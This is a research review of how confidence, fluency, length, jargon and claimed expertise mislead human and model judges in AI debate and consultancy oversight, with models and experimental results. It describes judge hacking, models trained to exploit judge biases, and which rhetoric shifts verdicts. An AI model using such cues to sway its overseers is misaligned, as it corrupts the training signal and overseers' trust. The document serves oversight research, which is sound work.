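# Confidence, fluency and authoritative style as cues that mislead oversight judges

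## Oversight judges and the cues that can mislead them

An oversight judge is the person or model who decides which AI-written argument or answer counts as correct. AI developers train language models partly on these decisions, and on a growing range of tasks the judge knows less than the model it is judging. Such a judge often cannot check the answer itself and has to rely on the argument for it. Arguments differ in style as well as content, for example in how certain they sound and how long they are. A judge may take these features, called style cues, as signs of correctness whether or not they are. When the judge's decisions are used in training, the model can learn the style the judge prefers.

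### Why the judge knows less, and what its verdict does

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how much a human can contribute in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed debate as a training method. A person can label a photograph for a model to imitate. Few people could demonstrate a robot's backflip, but most can tell a good one from a bad one, which is enough to train on. On harder tasks, a person may see the answer, and even an explanation of it, and still miss the flaw. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) give examples of such tasks in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, assessing a literature review takes a lot of time, and spotting a race condition (a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order) takes careful reasoning.

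Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call this difficulty "expertise-limited verification" and count it among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe. Their argument assumes that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough, which can fail to hold if style cues mislead the judges.

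Developers usually train models on judges' verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Irving and his co-authors also planned to train a model to predict human judgments of debates, since no developer can pay people to judge every debate.

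A developer can also use a language model as the judge, called a model judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose a judge smaller than the model in training, because a developer might well use last year's model to supervise next year's. They asked the judge for its verdict eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. If six votes went to the model that wrote the solution, it received 0.75 and its critic received 0.25. Arnesen and his co-authors used the judge's confidence directly as the reward, so if the judge was 70% sure of one side, that side received 0.7 and the other received 0.3.

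Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's vote, whether or not it makes the model's output more accurate. If the judge favours long critiques, training pushes the model to write them. The judge's random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a consistent bias does not. When a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being correct, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls it judge hacking.

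### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Suppose the question is why a ferry turned back to port. Answer A is a fuel leak, which is correct, and answer B is bad weather. The correct answer can be found in a forty-page ship's log, which both debaters can read but the judge cannot.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran their debates on questions about short stories, with the stories in the place of the log. Transferred to the ferry, their procedure goes like this:

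1. The judge reads the question and both answers and states a starting probability for each, probably close to 50%.
2. The debaters, assigned to the answers at random, write their opening statements at the same time without seeing each other's. Each may include short quotations from the log, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are verbatim.
3. The judge responds and updates the probabilities. If debater A has quoted an entry about fuel pressure, the judge might ask debater B to explain it.
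4. Debater A replies, then debater B, each defending one answer and attacking the other.
5. The judge either asks for another round, at a small cost to the judge's own score, or stops. The probabilities at that point are the verdict.

Other studies set up the debate differently. In the standard debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters write simultaneously for three rounds and the judge reads only the finished transcript. A second version lets the judge interject. Carro and her co-authors picked scientific topics that few people know, such as mirror life, rather than hiding a document, and asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton's group, which have no fixed sides, one model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other criticises it, and the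 judge decides whether the final answer is right.

All of these designs depend on the central claim made by Irving and his co-authors, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If debater B says that a storm forced the ferry back, debater A can quote the log's record of a light breeze. But the claim is about content, and it is less clear what debater A should do about an opponent who simply sounds better, since there is no false statement to refute.

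### Consultancy

In consultancy, the judge sees both answers, as in debate, but hears from only one AI, the consultant, which argues for one of them while the judge asks questions. The judge then chooses between the two answers. Michael's and Khan's groups both doubled the consultant's length limit so that judges would get about as much text per round as in a debate. A consultant that has to argue for bad weather can quote the log's mention of a gale warning and leave out the fuel pressure, and there is no opposing debater to bring it up.

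In most studies the consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. Michael et al. assigned the side at random, and Khan et al. ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer. The even split gives consultancy the same 50% baseline as debate, so the two accuracy figures are comparable. It also removes the reward for deference. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90%, but with the even split that judge scores 50%. Arnesen et al. found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones.

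Michael's group described consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one system that knows more and may not be reliable, and if the non-expert cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Any dishonesty under RLHF is a by-product, whereas in consultancy the researchers order it by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is presumably right more often than that, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that the even split probably makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. They also studied "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, to measure how far a protocol would amplify mistakes the AI already makes. An AI's assured tone might track its knowledge when it chooses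 its own answer, but an AI assigned an answer can sound equally assured about either one, in which case the judge can learn very little from its tone.

### Five style cues

The debater arguing for the fuel leak explanation says, "The engineer's log records falling fuel pressure an hour before the ferry turned." In each row below, the claim is the same but the manner is different.

| Style cue | What it is | The sentence with the cue |
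|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | How certain the argument sounds, as distinct from how likely it is to be right | "There is no doubt whatever: the engineer's log records falling fuel pressure an hour before the ferry turned." |
| Fluency | How smoothly the argument reads | "The fuel pressure fell, the engineer logged it, and an hour later the ferry turned." |
| Length | How many words the argument takes | "If we look at the engineer's log, we find that it records falling fuel pressure, in other words a drop in the pressure of the fuel, and that it records this drop an hour before the moment at which the ferry turned." |
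| Jargon | Technical or professional vocabulary where plain words would do | "The engineer's log documents progressive fuel-system depressurisation sixty minutes prior to the vessel's course reversal." |
| Claimed expertise | A statement of the speaker's credentials | "As a marine engineer of twenty years' standing, I can tell you that the engineer's log records falling fuel pressure an hour before the ferry turned." |

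Jargon and claimed expertise are authority cues, as are citations and appeals to experts. The literature has names for judges' biases towards two of the cues, length and jargon. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer arguments more than their content justifies. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines pro-jargon bias as treating specialised language as a sign of credibility or rigour even when it adds no information or reasoning.

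### Where style ends and evidence begins

A rough test is whether the opponent could use the same device just as easily. Someone arguing for the bad-weather answer could also write "There is no doubt whatever", but the log entry about fuel pressure wouldn't help them, because it makes a fuel leak more likely and a storm less so. The experiments with hidden texts mark this distinction on the page. The software verifies quotations and nothing else, and Khan's group told judges to trust only verified quotes.

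In practice, such cues are hard to separate from the substance of an argument. Length is the hardest, because a longer argument may contain more reasons. Liu and her co-authors had to add a supporting reason to fill out their verbose speeches, so a judge who preferred the longer version might have been responding to that reason. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of model judges, isolates length more cleanly by adding a fixed string of innocuous text, though few real arguments are padded this way. To stop critics from winning by volume, Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words in their 2026 training runs, but they acknowledge that the cap also stops critics from giving explanations that might have helped the judge.

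A citation such as "See the log, page 31" is evidence only if page 31 supports the claim, and a judge who cannot open the log cannot tell whether it does. Even a verified quotation can be presented in a way that influences the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it.

Style cues are sometimes informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals. A human engineer who mentions twenty years at sea gives the judge useful information, but a language model can write the same sentence without having had that career.

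### What it means for a cue to mislead

A style cue misleads a judge when adding it changes the verdict but not the correct answer or the evidence for it. Much persuasion is harmless, as when a judge reads the fuel-pressure entry and switches to the right answer.

To measure that, a researcher has to give the cue to each side in turn. Liu and her co-authors wrote debates about detective puzzles with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style. Sometimes that side accused the culprit, and sometimes it accused an innocent suspect. In the ferry example, with invented numbers, judges might choose the fuel leak 70% of the time without any cue, 80% when the fuel-leak side uses jargon, and 60% when the bad-weather side uses it. Jargon then moves the verdict ten percentage points towards whichever side uses it, which is half the difference between 80 and 60.

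Average accuracy across the two jargon conditions is 70%, the same as without jargon. Researchers who recorded only accuracy would find no effect, even though the jargon had influenced verdicts on both sides. Poor accuracy also doesn't show that style misled a judge, because the judge may have ignored style and overlooked a quotation.

This definition also counts the rise to 80% as misleading, even though more judges reached the right answer. Some of them reached it because of the jargon, so a training process that bases rewards on the verdict would reward jargon.

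### Calibration

Many studies ask judges which side they pick and how sure they are. This judge confidence is separate from the debater's expressed confidence. A debater can write "there is no doubt whatever" and leave the judge only 55% sure. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct.

Suppose a judge gives twenty verdicts. On ten of them the judge claims to be 60% sure and gets six right, which is perfect calibration. On the other ten the judge claims to be 90% sure and gets seven right, which is overconfident by 20 points. The average of the two gaps is a calibration error of 10 points, or 0.10. Michael's group calculated the error this way, sorting verdicts into bands ten points wide, and found an error of 0.11 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies with human speakers. To encourage honest reports, they scored each judge by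 the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Under this rule, a judge who stays at 50% loses one point, while a judge who goes to 90% loses only 0.15 if right but 3.3 if wrong.

This arithmetic does not work with every confidence scale. Carro and her co-authors used a rating from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A judge who picks between two answers with no confidence should still be right about half the time, so a rating of 0 does not correspond to 0% accuracy. Nor does a rating of 80 mean that the judge expects to be right 80% of the time. Researchers can still use such a scale to test whether verdicts with higher ratings are more often correct.

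A judge's confidence can also show the effect of a style cue that doesn't change the verdict. Suppose a paragraph of jargon raises a judge's confidence in the fuel leak from 70% to 85%. The fuel leak is the correct answer, and the judge would have chosen it anyway. But under the scoring that Arnesen and his co-authors used, the jargon raises the debater's reward from 0.70 to 0.85.

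## Theory: when a style cue is worth following

Following a style cue can be sensible when a listener cannot check the facts, because people who know a subject often sound surer than people who are guessing. An oversight judge benefits from following this cue only if correct arguments sound surer than wrong ones. But training a model on the verdicts of a judge who follows it rewards the model for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

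### Why people trust confident speakers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. An early report on the research (Wake Forest University, 2001) said that there were 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

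The students also thought that the overconfident advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Price and Stone attribute this to the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is more often right.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. As the British Psychological Society recounts, they found the unconfident witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explain the reversal by a presumption of calibration. Without other information, people take a speaker's confidence as a valid sign of being right, but they stop once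 they see that the speaker's confidence and accuracy don't match.

The two accounts make the same prediction for a judge who never finds out whether the speaker was right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested this with 377 people, mostly students, who guessed strangers' weights from photographs and then received advice. The advisor claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way).

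When participants learned after each photograph how the advisor had done, accurate advisors moved them by 0.82 and inaccurate ones by 0.53, while the advisor's confidence had no significant effect. Without this feedback, confident advisors moved them by 0.93 and hesitant ones by 0.60, regardless of accuracy. A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket. Confidence made these participants less likely to check, as 35% of those with a confident advisor bought feedback at least once, against 53% of those with a hesitant one.

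Participants who had not seen an accurate, confident advisor's record rated that advisor clearly less credible than participants who had, but they followed the advice just as much. Judges' own reports of whether a confident tone impressed them may therefore understate its effect.

Oversight judges are mostly in the position of the group without feedback, since a developer who could tell them which arguments were right would have little need for their verdicts. In a debate, the opponent can supply some of the missing feedback by showing that a claim is false, and the witness experiments suggest that this will reduce a debater's credibility more if the debater was confident in the claim. But the mistake that reduced those witnesses' credibility had nothing to do with the accident, so a debater might gain as much from exposing an irrelevant mistake as from refuting the opponent's argument.

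### Fluency and judged truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which was easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which was harder. The students judged the easily read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that increases processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, is likely to make a statement seem truer.

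The effect of colour contrast on belief now looks doubtful. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more inclined to believe them. When they pooled their results with published studies, the effect seemed less robust than psychologists had thought. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect on belief is much better established, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. A debater controls both wording and repetition, and on this evidence, making the same claim in all three rounds seems more likely to persuade a judge than wording it smoothly. However, the experiments used single statements, and arguments may work differently.

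Fluency also conflicts with jargon, one of the authority cues. Jargon makes an argument harder to read, which ought to make it less believable, but it can also make the author look like an expert. We cannot tell from the theory which effect is larger.

### Shortcuts for readers who cannot weigh the content

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, developed in the 1980s, describes when readers rely on such cues. People weigh the content of a message if they are both motivated and able to. If they lack either motivation or ability, they rely on "peripheral" cues, such as how many arguments there are or whether the source is an expert. A long argument can then persuade because it seems to contain many reasons, even if the reasons are weak.

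A paid oversight judge may be highly motivated but unable to evaluate an argument about, say, physics. Higher pay won't give the judge that ability, but a good opponent might help more by explaining the argument's flaw in terms the judge can follow.

Readers don't use every available cue. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied entirely on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Pictures that gave no evidence for the statement but probably made it easier to process had no effect. Claimed expertise may therefore matter more than fluency when both are present, but one experiment is weak evidence for this.

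The evidence is mixed on whether the confidence heuristic is a shortcut for people who don't want to think. Sah and colleagues describe it as effortless and intuitive. Yet Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a higher need for cognition) more strongly preferred the overconfident advisor. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except in situations where certainty was high. A developer therefore could not count on thoughtful judges to be less impressed by confidence.

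### The Bayesian case

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) argue that people learn to use fluency as a cue to truth because the two go together in their environment. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) uses Bayes' theorem to conclude that people are justified in using this cue as long as most of the statements they encounter are true.

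The cue validity of a confident tone is how many times more often it accompanies correct arguments than wrong ones. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 arguments are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. The cue validity is then 80/40, or 2. Since 400 correct and 200 wrong arguments sound confident, a judge who hears a confident argument should raise the probability that it is correct from 50% to 400/600, or 67%. In odds, the judge starts at 1:1 and multiplies by the cue validity to get 2:1. Of the hesitant arguments, 100 are correct and 300 are wrong, so a hesitant tone should lower the probability to 25%. A judge who accepted every confident argument and rejected every hesitant one would be right 700 times out of 1,000.

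Now suppose that a developer trains a model on this judge's verdicts and uses the judge's confidence as the reward, as Arnesen and his co-authors did. A confident argument earns 0.67 and a hesitant one 0.25, whether or not the answer is correct, so training favours confident arguments. If 95% of correct arguments and 95% of wrong ones end up with the confident tone, the ratio is 1 and the tone gives the judge no reason to move from 50%. A judge who still trusts the tone as before will say 67%, which is 17 points too high. Judging by tone alone now gives 500 correct verdicts out of 1,000.

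Training might also make wrong arguments sound confident more often than correct ones, perhaps because the model still hedges when it has real evidence to discuss. If 95% of wrong arguments and 80% of correct ones sounded confident, a confident tone should lower the judge's estimate slightly, to 46%.

The habit does the most harm when correct and wrong answers are equally common, as in most debate and consultancy studies. If an assistant is instead right 90% of the time, the judge starts with odds of 9:1 that an answer is correct. With the old habit, the judge moves to 18:1 (95%) for a confident answer and 3:1 (75%) for a hesitant one. The judge accepts both, so tone changes the reward but not the verdict.

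A cue can also lose its validity when AI debaters replace human ones. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed testing debate with people in all the roles. They worried that human liars would give themselves away by their tone of voice, their eye contact or the time they took to invent a lie. Honest debaters might then win for reasons that would not apply to AI debaters.

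### A simple model of the verdict

In practice, a judge has both evidence and style to go on. A simple model adds them together in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0, 67% is about 0.7 and 73% is 1.0. For a debate, the model is:

log-odds of choosing the correct answer = (weight on evidence × evidence gap) + (weight on style × style gap)

The evidence gap is how much stronger the case for the correct answer is than the case for the wrong one. The style gap is how much more polished the case for the correct answer is. The weights are how much the judge cares about each gap. Suppose both weights are 1, the evidence favours the correct answer by 1.0, and a polished style is worth 0.5.

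In consultancy, the judge hears only one speaker, so there is no opponent's polish to subtract from the consultant's. Polish always adds to the log-odds that the judge accepts the consultant's answer, which helps the judge when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

| Setting | Who uses the polished style | Log-odds of the correct verdict | Chance of the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
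| Debate | Neither side | 1.0 | 73% |
| Debate | Both sides | 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Debate | Only the wrong side | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Consultancy | A consultant with the correct answer | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Consultancy | A consultant with the wrong answer | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |

When two debaters are equally polished, their style cancels out, however much weight the judge gives it. If polish were worth 2.0 instead of 0.5, a judge would still be right in 73% of debates between two polished speakers. In consultancy, the same judge would be right 95% of the time when the consultant was right and 27% of the time when the consultant was wrong, or 61% overall if consultants were right half the time. Debate therefore has a theoretical advantage that doesn't depend on removing the judge's bias.

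It does require the two sides to be equally polished. We have some reason to expect this when the same model argues both sides, since both can use whatever style it has learned. But an honest debater may have doubts to report. Take the judge from the Bayesian example, who doubles the odds for a confident tone and divides them by three for a hesitant one. If the correct side hesitates and the wrong side sounds confident, the difference in style shifts the log-odds by 1.8 towards the wrong side, which outweighs the evidence. The judge then chooses the correct answer only 31% of the time, and training on such verdicts would teach the honest debater to stop admitting doubt.

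Style can also do harm when neither side has an advantage in it, by distracting the judge and the opponent from the evidence. People in the weight-guessing study bought less feedback when their advisor was confident, and a judge facing two very confident debaters might likewise ask fewer questions. Two long, technical arguments could make a decisive quotation easy to miss. Such distraction would appear in the model as a lower weight on evidence. If the weight fell from 1 to 0.5, accuracy would drop from 73% to 62%. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are in real debates.

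### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates two ways a judge can go wrong. One is low sensitivity, which means the judge is poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The other is response bias, a general inclination towards one response, such as accepting whatever a consultant proposes.

To calculate them for consultancy, we need the hit rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and the false alarm rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts). The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

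sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the answers apart. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

With a plain-spoken consultant, the judge in the table accepts 73% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.23 and a bias (c) of 0. With a polished consultant, it accepts 82% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones. Its d′ is almost unchanged at 1.22, but c falls to −0.30. The judge tells right from wrong about as well as before but is easier to convince. Arnesen's GPT-4-Turbo judge, which usually sided with its consultant, was biased in the same direction.

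Another judge might overlook evidence because the arguments are too long, and accept 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones. This judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as the judge who heard the polished consultant, but has a d′ of only 0.62 and no response bias. Someone who saw only the wrong answers each judge accepted could not tell the two judges apart.

Telling a judge to be more suspicious of consultants may reduce false alarms, but if the hit rate falls to match, the judge has only moved the criterion, c. Discounting style means giving it less weight while still responding to the evidence. When some consultants are polished and others are plain, discounting should improve sensitivity, d′, because the judge's verdicts will no longer vary with something unrelated to the answer.

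In debate, the same weakness appears as lower sensitivity instead, because a judge who favours whichever side is more polished need not favour either position overall.

### How debate's proponents treat judge error

Irving and Askell accept that a judge's biases could ruin a debate. They describe debate as an amplifier that adds reasoning a strong judge could not have done alone, but they say that debaters facing a weak judge learn to win with "convincing but wrong arguments". If this is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They call the threshold "only intuition" and say that, even if it exists, it is unclear which side people are on.

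Their main reply is that a biased judge may be good enough if the judge is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias. A debater can tell the judge that the opponent's certainty adds nothing to the evidence, and in the log-odds model, a judge who accepts this lowers the weight on style. But Sah's participants had nobody to point out the bias, and a confidently wrong opponent can make the same accusation against an honest debater, so it is unclear how much this helps.

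Irving and Askell also suggest choosing or training better judges. They are encouraged by forecasting research, in which some amateurs consistently outperformed professionals and a brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. They hope to find, train or assemble similar "superjudges". Another option is to restrict the debate, for instance to calm, factual statements, although they acknowledge that people might judge emotional debates better. If people cannot judge some kinds of question reliably, developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer them.

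Majority votes call for more caution because they strengthen whatever tendency the judges already have. If three independent judges are each right 62% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 31% of the time, as when the correct side hesitated in the earlier example, the majority is right 23% of the time. Judges who all favor confident arguments are also not independent, so adding more of them corrects fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

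In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues say a developer would have to show that human judges make only a limited amount of systematic error, and that the model that imitates them in training does too. To test the human judges, they propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. In fields where that isn't possible, researchers could at least check for known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge three gaps: good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, judges may have biases nobody has thought to test for, and no one knows how much error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

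They are still tentatively optimistic, partly because their sketch concerns AI research, where they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less. But debaters in a technical field have many chances to use jargon and claim expertise, so this is little reassurance about style cues. The structure of their debates may help more. The debaters break a question into smaller and smaller claims, and the human judges only the last one. If that claim is easy to check, the evidence gap should be large. At log-odds of 4.0, the judge is right 98% of the time, and a style disadvantage of 0.5 reduces this only to 97%.

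The UK AI Security Institute treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design, meaning that developers should look for procedures that produce good training signals from flawed judges. One idea on its agenda is to give more weight to verdicts the judge is confident in. This could backfire if a style cue such as jargon makes judges more confident, because the procedure would then give extra weight to the verdicts that the cue influenced.

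Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block claims on which they think humans are likely to be wrong. Irving's related protocol assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the judge is asked one of those questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of questions.

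This may be too hard for Alice. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters. In the ferry case, he would need to overrule only the answers to the few questions about the log. Choosing ε is also hard, because many questions have no known answers against which to count the judge's errors. Irving suggests raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it a little, and admits that this is not a great solution.

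He also thinks it is hard to say what ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong on very few of the questions they normally meet, but often wrong on the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards. Style cues make this harder, because the same question can be easy in one wording and misleading in another. A judge might correctly answer a plain question about whether the fuel pressure fell, but get it wrong when it is phrased in confident jargon. If few ordinary questions are phrased that way, the judge's error rate will look low, but debaters trained to win will use such phrasing whenever it works.

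## Controlled experiments on human judges of debates

Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric in detective-story debates moved human judges' verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. But only two of their four kinds of rhetoric, jargon and verbosity, are style cues, and the verbose speeches also contained extra reasons. Mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers decide an imitation trial, suggest that jargon can also backfire.

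### The detective-story debates

Liu and her co-authors used four short mysteries from a website whose readers vote on who is guilty. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the thick carpet. Another guest, Colonel Barrow, is innocent but wears a baggy suit with large pockets. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers had suspected most.

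The debates had six speeches. Both sides first retold the facts without accusing anyone, then made their accusations, and finally rebutted each other. They could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any. The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four kinds of rhetoric:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening speech and measures everything else against it.
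- Fallacies: the debater argues badly, for instance by distorting the opponent's claim or pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms. One of the sample sentences calls a discrepancy in a witness's account "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- Verbosity: the debater adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

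In each story, the debater who accused the culprit used each kind of rhetoric in two debates, and the debater who accused the innocent suspect did the same. With the plain debate, that makes 17 debates per story and 68 in all.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and dropped 31 of them, nearly all for reading faster than 400 words a minute. The remaining 369 judged one debate each. They never saw the story and could not question the debaters. Each earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

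### How far the rhetoric moved verdicts

When Side A, which spoke first, used the rhetoric, 66.9% of judges chose that side, compared with 49.7% when Side B used it, a difference of about 17 points. Half of this difference is the average shift towards the side using the rhetoric, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had registered their hypothesis in advance, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large shift (p = 0.002).

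A shift of 8.6 points would take a side from 50% to 58.6%, or about 0.35 in log-odds. If the evidence alone would lead a judge to the correct answer 73% of the time, rhetoric this strong on the wrong side would lower that to 66% in the log-odds model. This assumes that rhetoric affects judges who can use the evidence well as much as it affected Liu's judges. Those judges were right only about 52% of the time, so they seem to have got little from the evidence. Better-informed judges might rely less on rhetoric.

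Of the 72 judges who read a plain debate, 70.8% chose Side A. Rhetoric on Side B lowered this figure by 21 points, as expected, but rhetoric on Side A also lowered it, by 4 points. Perhaps rhetoric mainly helps the second speaker, or whichever side is behind. Or perhaps the 70.8% is too high by chance, since a sample of 72 can easily be off by ten points. The researchers' statistical model, which assumes that rhetoric helps both sides equally, estimates the figure at 61.0%. The 17-point difference between rhetoric on Side A and rhetoric on Side B is more reliable because it compares two groups of almost 150 judges and doesn't depend on the plain debates.

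The confidence interval accounts for chance differences between judges but not between stories. The effect of rhetoric might be larger or smaller in other stories, and four stories are too few to show how much it varies.

### Jargon and verbosity

About 75 judges saw each kind of rhetoric, which is too few to measure its effect precisely.

| Rhetoric | Judges | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
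|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four estimates favour the side using the rhetoric, but every interval includes zero, so none of the effects is statistically significant on its own. The differences between them could also easily be due to chance, so we can't conclude that verbosity works better than jargon.

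Of the four kinds of rhetoric, only jargon and verbosity are style cues. Anchoring and fallacies change the reasoning itself, and an opponent can point out a flaw such as a straw man. Averaging the estimates for jargon and verbosity gives a shift of about 9 points, and the published standard errors imply an interval of roughly 1 to 17. This is some evidence that the two cues together moved verdicts, but it is weaker than the evidence for all four kinds of rhetoric.

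The evidence is weaker still because Liu and her co-authors added new facts and arguments when they made speeches verbose. Their template lengthened the accusation from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven. One judge preferred a verbose accusation of Colonel Barrow because it mentioned his large pockets. In the researchers' list of reasons to suspect him, his access to the bedroom comes first and the pockets come second, so the verbose version may well have added the pockets.

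The jargon test is better controlled, since the debater presented the same facts in the same order. But a study would need roughly 340 judges for jargon alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 7 points.

The experiment did not test expressed confidence or fluency. The models had instructions to keep the level of certainty the same when they changed style. A language model also scored the speeches, and both sides had to earn at least 27 out of 30 on a scale that rewarded "clear, fluent, confident written delivery and tone." All the debaters therefore probably sounded fairly sure of themselves. An honest debater who admits doubt while the opponent admits none could be at a larger disadvantage than any this experiment measured.

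### How the researchers selected the rhetoric

Six language models judged each rewritten debate before any person read it. The researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift is therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and unselected jargon or verbosity might have a smaller effect.

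Training also selects for success, so the screening is somewhat realistic. But Liu's models used these kinds of rhetoric because the researchers told them to. A model trained on verdicts might come to use more effective kinds, or it might rely on good evidence because that wins more often. The screening also raises the possibility that rhetoric developed against model judges will work on people, but without a comparison group of unscreened debates, we can't tell how much the screening added.

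Another limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. The other side's speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so nobody told the judge that the jargon added nothing or that an argument was a straw man. The experiment therefore didn't test Irving and Askell's hope that a debater can correct a judge's bias by pointing it out. Judges who later identified the side with the rhetoric had chosen that side less often, which is encouraging, although some may have labelled it biased because they had already rejected it.

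### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The difference was larger in the plain debates, where judges were right 75% and 32% of the time, respectively.

Liu and her co-authors say that their design isolates the effect of speaking order, because the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But they never ran the same story in both orders. Judges might have done better on the stories in which the accuser spoke first because those stories were easier.

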